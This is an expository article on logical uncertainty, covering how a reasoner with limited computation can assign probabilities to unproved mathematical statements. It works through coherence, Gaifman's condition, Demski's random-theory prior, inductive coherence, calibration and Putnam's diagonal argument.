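# Universal Prediction with Limited Computation and Probabilities for Unproved Mathematical Statements

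## Why a reasoner with limited time needs probabilities for mathematical statements

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth follows from what one already accepts, but which one has not worked out. Unlike uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, which further observation could reduce, it can be reduced only by more calculation. Researchers in logic, probability and the theory of computation study how a person or program with limited computing time should assign probabilities to such statements. One approach treats the truth values of a long list of statements as a sequence to predict, and pools or compares the forecasts of every program up to some length and running time.

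Take the statement "the first digit of 3↑↑↑3 is 1". One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3³ = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. In general, if ↑ⁿ means n arrows, then 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k−1)) for n > 1 and k > 1, with 3↑ⁿ1 = 3.

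A tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, yet its first digit is easy to find. Multiplying the exponent, 3²⁷, by log₁₀ 3 gives a number whose fractional part is about 0.0997, so the tower begins with the digits 1258. This method requires log₁₀ 3 to a few more decimal places than the exponent has digits. For five threes, that means about 3.6 trillion places. For six, the number of places is itself a number 3.6 trillion digits long, and the tower in the example has more than seven trillion threes. Nobody knows a shortcut, and Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the digit.

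They also think that, for a quick answer, the only reasonable probability that 3↑↑↑3 begins with a 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 30%. The number is a power of 3, and about 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1, in line with Benford's law on leading digits. (For the first billion powers, the counts in *The Surprising Accuracy of Benford's Law in Mathematics* (2019) match the law almost exactly.) The first digit is not random, so the 30% reflects the knowledge of someone who knows how often powers of 3 begin with a 1 and has no quick way to tell this power from the rest. Someone with a fast test that did better than the overall frequency should use that test instead of answering 30%.

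### Proofs, programs and what they cost

An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, and a theorem is the last statement of such a list. A statement is refutable if its negation is a theorem. Two sets of axioms come up often in this subject: Peano arithmetic, for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of their work. A program can check proofs mechanically, so it can print every theorem of either system by going through all possible lists of statements. Each theorem eventually appears, but no program can work out in advance, for every theorem, an upper limit on how long that will take.

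A program is a finite text of exact instructions, and its running time is the number of elementary steps it takes on a given input. It runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length, such as n³ for an input of n symbols. Doubling the input's length multiplies a limit of n³ by eight, but it squares a limit of 2ⁿ. Theorists use "polynomial time" as a rough stand-in for "fast". The description length of a program X, written K(X), is the number of bits needed to write X in a fixed code. A program with a short description can still have a very long running time. For example, a program that computes 3↑↑↑3 by repeated multiplication takes only a few lines to write but would never finish in practice.

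A little computation can change the sensible probability of a mathematical statement well before it settles whether the statement is true. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives the example of guessing whether a large number N is prime. Before any divisibility test, a reasonable probability is 1/ln N, which is about 1 in 2,300 for a number of 1,000 digits. If the number turns out to be odd, the probability doubles to about 1 in 1,150, and if it is also not divisible by 3 or 5, the probability rises to roughly 1 in 610. The reasoner can make these updates after three short divisions, without learning any new fact about the physical world.

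### Logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory does not allow these numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the rules for statements: no probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible statements holds is the sum of their probabilities. If A implies B, then B holds either with A or without it, and these cases are incompatible, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). P(B) is therefore at least P(A).

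The rule that B must be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B causes trouble when B is a theorem nobody has proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If this claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the claim gets probability 0. Likewise, "the first digit of 3↑↑↑3 is 1" must get 0 or 1, whichever is right, and cannot get 30%. Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for this requirement to be immediately certain of everything that follows from what one accepts. Updating by Bayes' theorem doesn't help, because learning a statement that already had probability 1 leaves every other probability unchanged.

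A serious argument for the rules is that someone whose betting odds break them will accept a set of bets that loses money however the world turns out. A theorem is true however the world turns out, so a bet against it is a sure loss. But an opponent can exploit this only if they know which statement is the theorem, and in the 3↑↑↑3 example no opponent does.

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), Good found it natural, at least for betting, to give a probability of about 1/10 to "the millionth figure of π is a 7", but conceded that his own theory forced him to reject that judgment. A laptop can now compute the figure in seconds, and it is not a 7. Good weakened an axiom so that two equivalent statements must have equal probabilities only if "you have seen that" they are equivalent. He considered the question practical because applied mathematicians and chess players often save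 time by assuming a theorem merely because it is very likely. Ian Hacking took up the problem in 1967, and Garrabrant and colleagues count him among those who would relax the requirement that P(A) ≤ P(B) until the reasoner has proved that A implies B.

In 1983 the philosopher Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, connected logical omniscience with the puzzle of how a long-known fact can raise confidence in a theory. Astronomers had known of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over half a century when Einstein found in 1915 that his field equations explained it, and the discovery raised his confidence in them. He had learned a logical relation between theory and fact, which a logically omniscient Einstein would have known from the start. Garber also thought it absurd to call someone irrational for not knowing the least prime above one million, when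 nobody would call someone irrational for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Weakening the rules permits a probability of 30%, but it also permits 3% and 97%. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't settle which number a reasoner should choose before it has the proof.

A mathematician deciding whether to spend a year on a conjecture acts on some degree of confidence in it, whatever one calls that confidence. *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), a post on the weblog Three-Toed Sloth, argues that anyone who gives up closure under deduction is no longer talking about probability as mathematicians have understood it since Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933. This seems right about the standard theory. It means that a figure like 30% needs some justification other than those axioms, but it doesn't remove the mathematician's need for a figure.

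### Three kinds of statement

Some statements are decidable but would take too much computation to settle. For example, a known program would settle the statement about 3↑↑↑3 after finitely many steps, and one could write those steps out as a proof or a refutation. Which statements are out of reach depends on how much computation is available. Good's digit of π was out of reach in 1950 but can now be computed.

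An open conjecture is a statement for which nobody has a proof, a refutation or a procedure certain to produce one of them. For 167 years the most famous example was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a certain function and through them the distribution of the primes. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that, before the check was complete, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the likelihood that the proof was correct at 98 to 99 percent. His figure expresses logical uncertainty,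 because by then the question was mostly whether some 17 million lines of code would pass a checker, which is a matter of computation. Whether a conjecture is open depends on what is known on a given date, and that status now changes quickly. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) reports that hundreds of long-standing problems had been solved since September 2026.

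A statement is independent of a set of axioms if the axioms neither prove nor disprove it. For example, a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 implies that "No contradiction follows from the axioms of Peano arithmetic" is independent of those axioms, assuming, as nearly everyone does, that they are true of the whole numbers. The statement is not independent of ZFC, which proves it.

So "unprovable" has two senses. It may mean that a proof is out of reach in the time available, which covers the long computations and any open conjecture with an undiscovered proof or refutation. It may also mean that the statement can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, which covers the independent ones. Nobody yet knows which sense applies to an open conjecture. Before November 2026, no one could rule out that the Riemann hypothesis was independent of the usual axioms, and no program can correctly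 sort all statements into provable, refutable and independent.

Standard probability theory allows doubt about a mathematical statement only if the statement can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. As Yuan explains, someone who accepts Peano arithmetic can obey all the rules of probability and still be unsure whether the axioms are consistent, since they leave that question open, but cannot be unsure about a digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues, in their 2015 paper, draw a related contrast between two research problems. If a program may revise its probabilities forever and only the limit counts, it can reach 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable statement by waiting for the proofs, so only the independent statements are difficult. If the program has to answer by a deadline, it is already difficult to assign probabilities to the results of long computations.

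### Scoring a probability for a fixed fact

A loss function turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. When a forecaster gives probability p to a statement, the squared loss is (1 − p)² if the statement is true and p² if it is false. The logarithmic loss is −log₂ p if the statement is true and −log₂(1 − p) if it is false. Because the logarithm is base 2, this loss is measured in bits, like description length.

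Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 to a statement that turns out to be false. The two middle columns of the table show their losses. The last two show the average loss of someone who assigns the same probability to each of 100 statements, 30 of which are true.

| Forecast | Squared loss, statement false | Logarithmic loss, statement false | Average squared loss, 30 of 100 true | Average logarithmic loss, 30 of 100 true |
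|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.51 bits | 0.21 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.70 | infinite |

A forecast of 0 would have beaten all three on the single false statement, with no loss. Over the hundred statements it does worse than 0.3, with an average squared loss of 0.30 and an infinite logarithmic loss. Under either rule the best constant forecast is the actual frequency, which is why a loss function can favor a forecast of 30% for first digits even though each digit is fixed. The rules differ mainly in how much they penalize misplaced certainty. The squared loss for one such mistake is at most 1, while the logarithmic loss is infinite and no other forecasts can offset it.

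We may want four things from a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. The first is coherence, which means that every theorem gets probability 1, every refutable statement gets 0, and probabilities add correctly over incompatible statements. For example, the probabilities of the nine possible first digits of 3↑↑↑3 must add up to 1. The second is calibration, which means that about 30% of the statements given probability 30% are true. The third is low loss, which depends not only on calibration but also on how well the method distinguishes likely statements from unlikely ones. The fourth is that the method should run quickly and have a short description. A stored table of answers is fast, but its description grows with every statement it covers.

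## Coherent probabilities and statements that no proof settles

Fix a set of axioms T that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic, and let P be a rule that gives every sentence in the language of T a number from 0 to 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call P coherent with respect to T if it meets two conditions:

- If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
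- If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

It also follows that P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1, because T proves "φ or not φ" and proves that φ and its negation are not both true. A refutable sentence therefore has probability 0. A claim about the output of a finite computation, such as the first digit of 3↑↑↑3, still has probability 0 or 1, and only independent statements can have a probability in between.

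A complete, consistent extension of T is a set of sentences that includes every theorem of T, contains exactly one of φ and "not φ" for each sentence φ, and implies no contradiction. Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that every coherent P is a weighted mixture of such extensions, where P(φ) is the total weight of the extensions that contain φ. The weights come from P itself. If we list all sentences as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, we can sort the extensions by whether they contain φ₁, then φ₂, and so on. The extensions that contain φ₁ but not φ₂ together get the weight P(φ₁ and not φ₂). The second condition ensures that when the next sentence splits a group in two, the weights of the two parts add up to the weight of the group.

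The sentence "No contradiction follows from the axioms of Peano arithmetic", called Con here, is independent of those axioms. Some extensions of Peano arithmetic contain Con and others contain its negation. A coherent P may put weight 0.9 on the extensions that contain Con and 0.1 on the others. But every extension contains the correct value of the millionth digit of π, so no choice of weights gives a claim about that digit a probability of 1/10.

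### Why no program computes a coherent assignment

Suppose a program could compute a coherent P over Peano arithmetic to any desired accuracy. We could then write a sorting program that computes P(φ) to within 1/4 and outputs "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This leads to a contradiction in four steps.

1. The sorting program always gives an output. For a theorem its estimate is at least 3/4, so it outputs "yes". For a refutable sentence its estimate is at most 1/4, so it outputs "no".
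2. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves yields a sentence G that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "the sorting program outputs 'no' on G".
3. If the program outputs "no" on G, the steps of that run amount to a proof that it does. Peano arithmetic then proves G, and by step 1 the output should have been "yes".
4. If the program outputs "yes" on G, the steps of the run prove that it does not output "no". Peano arithmetic then refutes G, and by step 1 the output should have been "no".

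So no such program exists, provided that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The argument puts no limit on running time, so faster hardware would not help. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) reach the same conclusion differently in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. From a computable P, one could compute a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic by going through the sentences in order and choosing each sentence or its negation so that all the choices so far have positive joint probability. Gödel's theorem rules out such a computable extension. Nor can a program produce lower bounds that converge to P. Subtracting a lower bound on P(not φ) from 1 gives an upper bound on P(φ), so the upper and lower bounds would close in on the exact value, making P computable.

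### Gaifman's condition and arithmetical truth

Coherence constrains claims about infinitely many numbers only loosely. Gaifman's 1964 paper added a condition that ties them to their instances:

P(some x satisfies ψ) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)).

Equivalently, the probability that every x satisfies ψ is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that 0, 1, …, n all do. The condition is natural if the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, because a long enough search would then find any exception to a universal claim.

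Yet Gaifman's condition removes all the choice that coherence left in assigning probabilities. Con is the universal claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves this for each number separately, so the statement that none of 0, 1, …, n encodes such a proof has probability 1 for every n. Gaifman's condition then requires Con itself to have probability 1, which rules out 0.9.

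Mercier and colleagues show that the same thing happens to every sentence of arithmetic. Sentences that a finite computation can check already have probability 1 if true and 0 if false. Next come sentences that put "there is an x such that" in front of a checkable formula. If such a sentence is true, some number k is an example, and the probability that there is an example up to n reaches 1 when n reaches k. If it is false, that probability is 0 for every n, so its limit, which is the probability of the sentence, is also 0. (Coherence alone would not be enough for this, because a false existence claim may be independent, as "not Con" is.) A universal claim is the negation of an existence claim, so its probability also matches its truth value. The argument then repeats for sentences with two alternating quantifiers, such as "for every x there is a y", then three, and so on. Every sentence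 of arithmetic is equivalent to one of these, so P gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If a formula of arithmetic could define a coherent P that satisfies Gaifman's condition, then "P(φ) = 1" would pick out exactly those sentences. So such a P is not only uncomputable, but no formula of arithmetic can define it.

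This is a problem for a project that Hilary Putnam described in the 1950s. He wanted probabilities that a machine could use, for a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses. In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir built a theory for such languages in which the symbols of arithmetic always refer to the ordinary whole numbers. Mercier and colleagues prove that this assumption implies Gaifman's condition. They therefore drop the assumption and require only that P respect what the axioms prove, which leaves the two conditions for coherence at the start of this section.

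The weaker framework does have definable probabilities. One construction goes through a list of all sentences and adds each one to the axioms, unless its negation already follows from what is there, in which case it adds the negation. A program can imitate this by adding sentences provisionally and revising its choices whenever it finds a proof that one of them must be removed. It revises its choice for each sentence only finitely often, so the resulting P is limit-computable, or Δ₂, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that converges to the right value. These values are all 0 or 1. To get values in between that evidence can change, Mercier and colleagues run the construction from several different lists of empirical facts and average the results.

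They still find such a P too inaccessible to use. The user never knows how far the current guess is from the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. A statistician who relies on large samples at least has theorems about how fast the error shrinks. This is a serious complaint because the limit for a decidable statement is just its truth value, and a reasoner with a deadline has only the current guess. Mercier and colleagues also prove that no coherent P belongs to a simpler class, so any improvement must come from constraints on the guesses.

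### Drawing a theory at random

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) gives a more systematic way to assign probabilities to the independent statements. The method draws sentences at random forever, with short ones more likely than long ones, and keeps each sentence unless it contradicts the axioms together with the sentences already kept. P(φ) is the probability that φ is ever kept.

This P is coherent. The process eventually adds every theorem, because a theorem never contradicts anything in the collection, and it never adds a refutable sentence. For any other φ, at least one of φ and "not φ" can always still be added, so the process eventually adds one of them, which rules out the other. The final collection is therefore a complete, consistent extension, and the random draws determine how much weight each extension gets.

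A small example shows how much the probabilities depend on the way sentences are drawn. Suppose the axioms leave A and B undecided but prove that they are not both true. The pool contains only A, B, "not A" and "not B", and each draw is equally likely to produce any of the four. With probability 1/4, A comes first and is kept. If B or "not A" comes first, A can never be added. If "not B" comes first, also with probability 1/4, A and "not A" are both still admissible and equally likely to come next. So P(A) = 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The table compares this with two rules that halve a sentence's chance of being drawn for each extra symbol.

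| Sampling rule | P(A) | P(B) | P(neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| "Not" counts as one extra symbol | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| "Not" counts as one extra symbol, and B is one symbol longer than A | 0.519 | 0.370 | 0.111 |

Every row is coherent, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one to another. A notation that made B shorter than A would reverse the last row. If the pool also contained a sentence C that the axioms prove, C would get probability 1 under all three rules. The sampling rule therefore affects only the probabilities of independent statements, and it determines whatever the axioms leave open about them.

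*Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* suggests instead choosing the probabilities that score best in the worst case, when an adversary decides which extension is true. Under logarithmic loss, this gives a single independent sentence probability 1/2, whatever its length.

Preferring short sentences also has an odd effect on frequencies. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Hahn considers 10¹⁰⁰ unrelated statements and supposes that the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of them are true. One would expect each statement to get a probability of about 0.9. Demski's process instead tosses a fair coin for each statement as it comes up. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ tosses it has used up the permitted falsehoods, so it must make all the rest true. Statements with short descriptions tend to come up early, so they get a probability of about 0.5. Under this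 process, the exceptions to a statistical rule tend to be the statements that are easiest to write down, even when they have no logical connection with anything else.

Nobody can run Demski's process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a collection of sentences is consistent. Demski approximates it by repeated sampling. Each run draws sentences until either φ or "not φ" appears, spends a fixed time looking for contradictions, and removes a sentence when it finds a contradiction. Later runs search for longer, and the proportion of runs that end with φ converges to P(φ). The prior is therefore limit-computable, as are the limiting beliefs of the logical inductors developed later.

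### Learning a generalization from its instances

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, want a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a generalization, and no exception, to approach certainty that it is true. Demski's prior lacks this property. The paper's example is a reasoner who has seen only black ravens. If the prior treats each raven's color as a separate toss of a fair coin, the next raven is black with probability 1/2, however many black ravens the reasoner has seen. The next m ravens are all black with probability 1/2ᵐ, so "all ravens are black" has probability 0 and no number of observations can raise it.

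Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior can learn every generalization of the relevant kind exactly when it satisfies two conditions. The first is Gaifman's condition. The second, which they name after the nineteenth-century mathematician Cournot, is that a sentence must have positive probability if it could be true in a world where every existence claim that holds has an example with a name. One way to construct such a prior is to list all the sentences that could be true in such a world, choose for each a world of this kind where it is true, and give the i-th world the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are then 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. They also ask that new knowledge change the prior as little as possible, as measured by relative entropy. When the new knowledge consists of facts known for certain, this is equivalent to ordinary conditioning.

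However, no program can determine which sentences belong on the list, as Hutter and colleagues acknowledge. And once such a prior gives the axioms of Peano arithmetic probability 1, the argument from Gaifman's condition applies, so the prior gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Gaifman's condition can also conflict with a stronger form of open-mindedness, which requires positive probability for every consistent sentence. Peano arithmetic does not refute "not Con", so a fully open-minded reasoner would give it positive probability, but Gaifman's condition requires probability 0. Demski's prior is open-minded in this stronger sense, because "not Con" might be drawn before Con. It therefore violates Gaifman's condition, and Demski concedes that the probability of a generalization need not approach 1 as its instances accumulate.

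Requiring certainty in the limit only for the simplest true generalizations, those of the form "every n passes this check", also has a drawback. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that if a program's probabilities converge to 1 on all true statements of this form and meet some plausible coherence conditions, then they converge to arbitrarily low values on some true statements of the form "for every m there is an n that passes this check". "There are infinitely many twin primes" has this second form. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced the result.

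### Coherence over a limited stock of deductions

The methods so far describe where a reasoner's probabilities should end up. In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Gaifman considered a reasoner who is still thinking. In Demski's summary, the reasoner assigns probabilities only to a finite set of sentences, and these must agree only with deductions whose steps are all in that set. Gaifman's example is Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, this implies that 0 = 1, but nobody proved the number composite until 1876 or found its factors until 1903. Mersenne can keep his belief if the set contains no proof that the number is composite, but the belief must have probability 0 if the set includes the full multiplication of 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287.

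No manageable stock of sentences contains the computation of 3↑↑↑3, so the proposal allows a probability of 30% that the number's first digit is 1, but it also allows 3%, as Good's weakened axiom does. It gives no guidance for choosing between them. Its probabilities are also unstable, because adding one sentence to the stock can complete a proof and suddenly overturn a probability.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that an opponent can manipulate a reasoner who conditions on each theorem as someone proves it. By choosing which theorems to prove, the opponent can push a statement's probability as far up or down as they like, even though every proof is correct. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's solution, which keeps Demski's random draws but rejects a sentence only when it contradicts earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A program can check this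 with a truth table. If the reasoner updates on proofs in a suitable way, the opponent can no longer push the probabilities arbitrarily far, and the probabilities still converge to a coherent assignment.

### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant and colleagues put their constraints on the guesses themselves. Let Mₙ(φ) be the probability that a program gives φ at stage n of its work. Convergence to a coherent P is a weak requirement, since the program could give a theorem any probability it liked until the day it found the proof. They call a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … quickly computable if some program prints them in order and reaches φₙ within a time polynomial in n. M is inductively coherent (an earlier name was uniformly coherent) if three things hold:

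- The probability Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction.
- Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and T proves that each φₙ implies φₙ₊₁.
- Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and T proves, for each n, that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

Most of the definition's strength comes from the third condition. If every φₙ is a theorem, then exactly one of φₙ, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so Mₙ(φₙ) must tend to 1, even if the shortest proof of φₙ grows too fast for the program to find it by stage n. A single sentence repeated forever is also a quickly computable sequence, so the limit of M is coherent in the ordinary sense.

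To meet these conditions, Garrabrant and colleagues modified Demski's prior so that it draws programs instead of sentences. They feed random bits to a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and read its output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite. Short programs come up more often, as in Solomonoff's universal prior. They add the whole list to the collection if it is consistent with what is already there, and otherwise discard it. A short program that prints an endless series of theorems is now likely to be drawn early, and all its theorems then enter the collection together, whether or not anyone has proved them.

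For each n, the nine statements "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is d", with d from 1 to 9, are quick to write down, and exactly one is provably true. The conditions extend from three statements to any fixed number, so the nine probabilities at stage n must add up to nearly 1 once n is large, long before anyone could compute the digit. However, the definition does not require the probability for d = 1 to be near 30%. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, where a sensible reasoner would give each possible digit a probability of 10% but an inductively coherent one might not.

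They also give up speed. "Early" refers to the stage number, and a single stage may take exponential time or longer. Stage n of their own program uses 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each. Stage 3 therefore uses 64 random bits, and if the program averages over their combinations one by one, it has to go through about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them.

The failure with frequencies probably has a more fundamental cause than a gap in the definition. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* applies the modified prior to a sequence that behaves like tosses of a coin with a 30% chance of "true". A program that predicts every toss soon makes a mistake and is eliminated. After 1,000 tosses, the programs that have predicted all of them correctly keep a total weight of roughly 2⁻⁸⁸⁰, since each toss carries about 0.88 bits of information. But a program may also make no predictions until the thousandth toss. Specifying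 the number 1,000 adds only about 20 bits to its length, so programs of this kind keep a weight of roughly 2⁻²⁰, up to a constant factor. They dominate the forecast for the next toss even though they were never tested on the earlier ones. The argument is a sketch, and it leaves open whether programs that predict only occasionally could fix the problem, though its author thinks this very unlikely.

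## Calibration for facts that are already fixed

The modified Demski prior converges to coherent probabilities and apparently still gets frequencies wrong. Calibration makes the missing requirement exact. Take a list of statements, and let xₜ be 1 if statement t is true and 0 if it is false. A forecaster goes down the list, outputs a probability pₜ for each statement and then learns xₜ. For every probability d that it uses, let n(d) be the number of statements that received d, and a(d) the fraction of them that are true. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, defines the calibration error after T statements as the average distance between forecast and frequency:

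K = Σ (n(d)/T) × |a(d) − d|, summed over every d in use.

A forecaster is calibrated if K tends to 0 as T grows. The formula contains only forecasts and outcomes, so it applies to digits of π as well as to rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considered this reliance on outcomes alone an advantage even for the weather. He doubted that a day has a "true" probability of rain, and preferred to treat a forecast as an estimate of the outcome itself, which is 0 or 1.

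### Calibrated and useless

Let statement n be "3ⁿ begins with a 1", for n from 1 to 20. Six of the twenty are true, namely those with n = 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19. The table compares three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the 6 true statements | Forecast for the 14 false statements | Calibration error K | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
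| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant forecaster has no calibration error, although it does not distinguish between statements. The cautious forecaster separates them completely but has a worse K. Foster and Vohra (2011) use a similar table in *Calibration* to suggest that calibration is a weak criterion and easy to meet.

A stricter criterion, which they trace to Dawid, also applies to parts of the list. Before the forecaster learns xₙ, a checking rule decides whether to mark statement n. In the long run, the average forecast for the marked statements must also match the fraction of them that are true. Here is how the constant forecast of 30% fares under five rules.

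| Rule marks statement n if | Statements marked | True among them |
|---|---|---|
| always | 20 | 30% |
| n is even | 10 | 0% |
| n is odd | 10 | 60% |
| statement n − 1 is true | 6 | 0% |
| statement n − 2 is true | 5 | 100% |

The odd and even rules reveal the constant forecaster's error only on a short list, because in the long run about 30.1% of the powers with even exponents begin with a 1, and so do about 30.1% of those with odd exponents. The last two rules still reveal the error on a long list. Tripling a number that begins with a 1 gives a number that begins with a 3, 4 or 5, so two neighboring statements are never both true. Multiplying a number that begins with a 1 by 9 usually gives another number that begins with a 1, so about 85% of the statements two places after a true one are true.

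### Rules that could compute the answer

A checking rule must not use the outcome it is checking. A rule with access to tomorrow's weather could mark only the dry days and make every forecast of rain look too high. Dawid's rules avoid this because they may use anything known the day before, but nothing later. The first digit of 3ⁿ is already fixed, so a program with enough time can compute it and mark n exactly when the digit is not 1. Calibration under every computable rule would therefore push the forecasts for powers of 3 toward 0 and 1. A forecast of 30% can be calibrated only if the rules' running time is limited.

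Fixing the rules largely determines the forecasts. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two series of forecasts that meet his criterion must agree in the limit. Suppose that one forecaster exceeds another by more than 0.05 infinitely often, and that a rule marks those statements. Their average forecasts on the marked statements then differ by more than 0.05, so they cannot both match the frequency. The agreed values depend on the information the forecasts take into account. For mathematical statements, running time seems to play the role of this information, because the argument works only if the rule has enough time to run both forecasters. A later section discusses irreducible patterns, which are lists on which no fast rule can show that a constant forecast is miscalibrated.

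### The diagonal argument

For every deterministic forecasting program F, another program can construct a list on which F fails:

1. Run F with an empty record to get p₁. Set x₁ = 1 if p₁ is below 1/2, and x₁ = 0 otherwise.
2. Give F the record x₁ and run it to get p₂. Set x₂ by the same rule.
3. Continue in this way, always giving F the whole record so far.

The probability F gives differs from the truth value by at least 1/2 on every statement. Its squared loss is therefore at least 0.25 per statement and its logarithmic loss at least 1 bit, so it never does better than a forecaster that always answers 0.5. The program that constructs the list could predict the truth values with no loss. F is also miscalibrated, because all statements that receive the same probability have the same truth value, which makes K at least 1/2 at every stage.

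The truth values are decidable facts, each of the form "this program outputs 1 at step t". The program computes xₜ by running F on the first t statements and doing little else. A forecaster with a time limit therefore fails on some list that a slightly slower program can compute.

Laplace's rule of succession gives the next statement probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r of the first n statements prove true. Against the construction, it outputs 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. The list follows an obvious alternating pattern, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The forecasts approach 1/2 and half the statements are true, so the rule would look calibrated if nearby forecasts were grouped together. But the construction exploits K, which counts forecasts of 3/7 and 1/2 separately.

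Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. As *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains, Putnam showed that no computable method can eventually give probability above 1/2 to each next step of every computable pattern. He concluded that a "cleverest possible" learning machine cannot exist. Carnap replied that no physicist would take seriously a law like Putnam's example, in which the prime-numbered positions are red. That reply is much weaker for lists of mathematical statements, where patterns tied to the primes are common.

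Putnam also believed that the argument doesn't apply to scientists, because they choose among theories that people actually propose. Sterkenburg disagrees, since any specific method, including a fixed way of proposing theories, can be defeated by the same construction. Sterkenburg's later chapter, *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), quotes the statistician Schervish's quip that nature may not be subject to statisticians' computability restrictions. The diagonal argument applies even in a computable world, because the list that defeats F is computable.

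Working from probability theory, Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, under any checking rule that respects the time order. He found this hard to accept, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and no realistic forecaster would dismiss that possibility. By his argument, a forecaster is also incoherent if they notice that it rained on only 20% of the "30%" days and lower the next 30% to 20% for that reason. The result made him less confident that coherence applies universally. He doubted that a coherent distribution could be "self-calibrating", meaning calibrated whatever happens, but he did not rule it out. Joseph Kadane was less troubled. In a comment printed with the article, he pointed out that no finite run of outcomes contradicts a claim about a limit, and that a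 complete prior already specifies the response to every possible record.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled Dawid's question. Suppose the true chance of rain depends on the forecast probability x: it is x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and some number smaller than x otherwise. Then it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%. Oakes's argument also applies to uncomputable priors. In his comment on it, Dawid concluded that "there is no universal algorithm" for induction, which Sterkenburg takes to be the usual lesson of Putnam's argument too.

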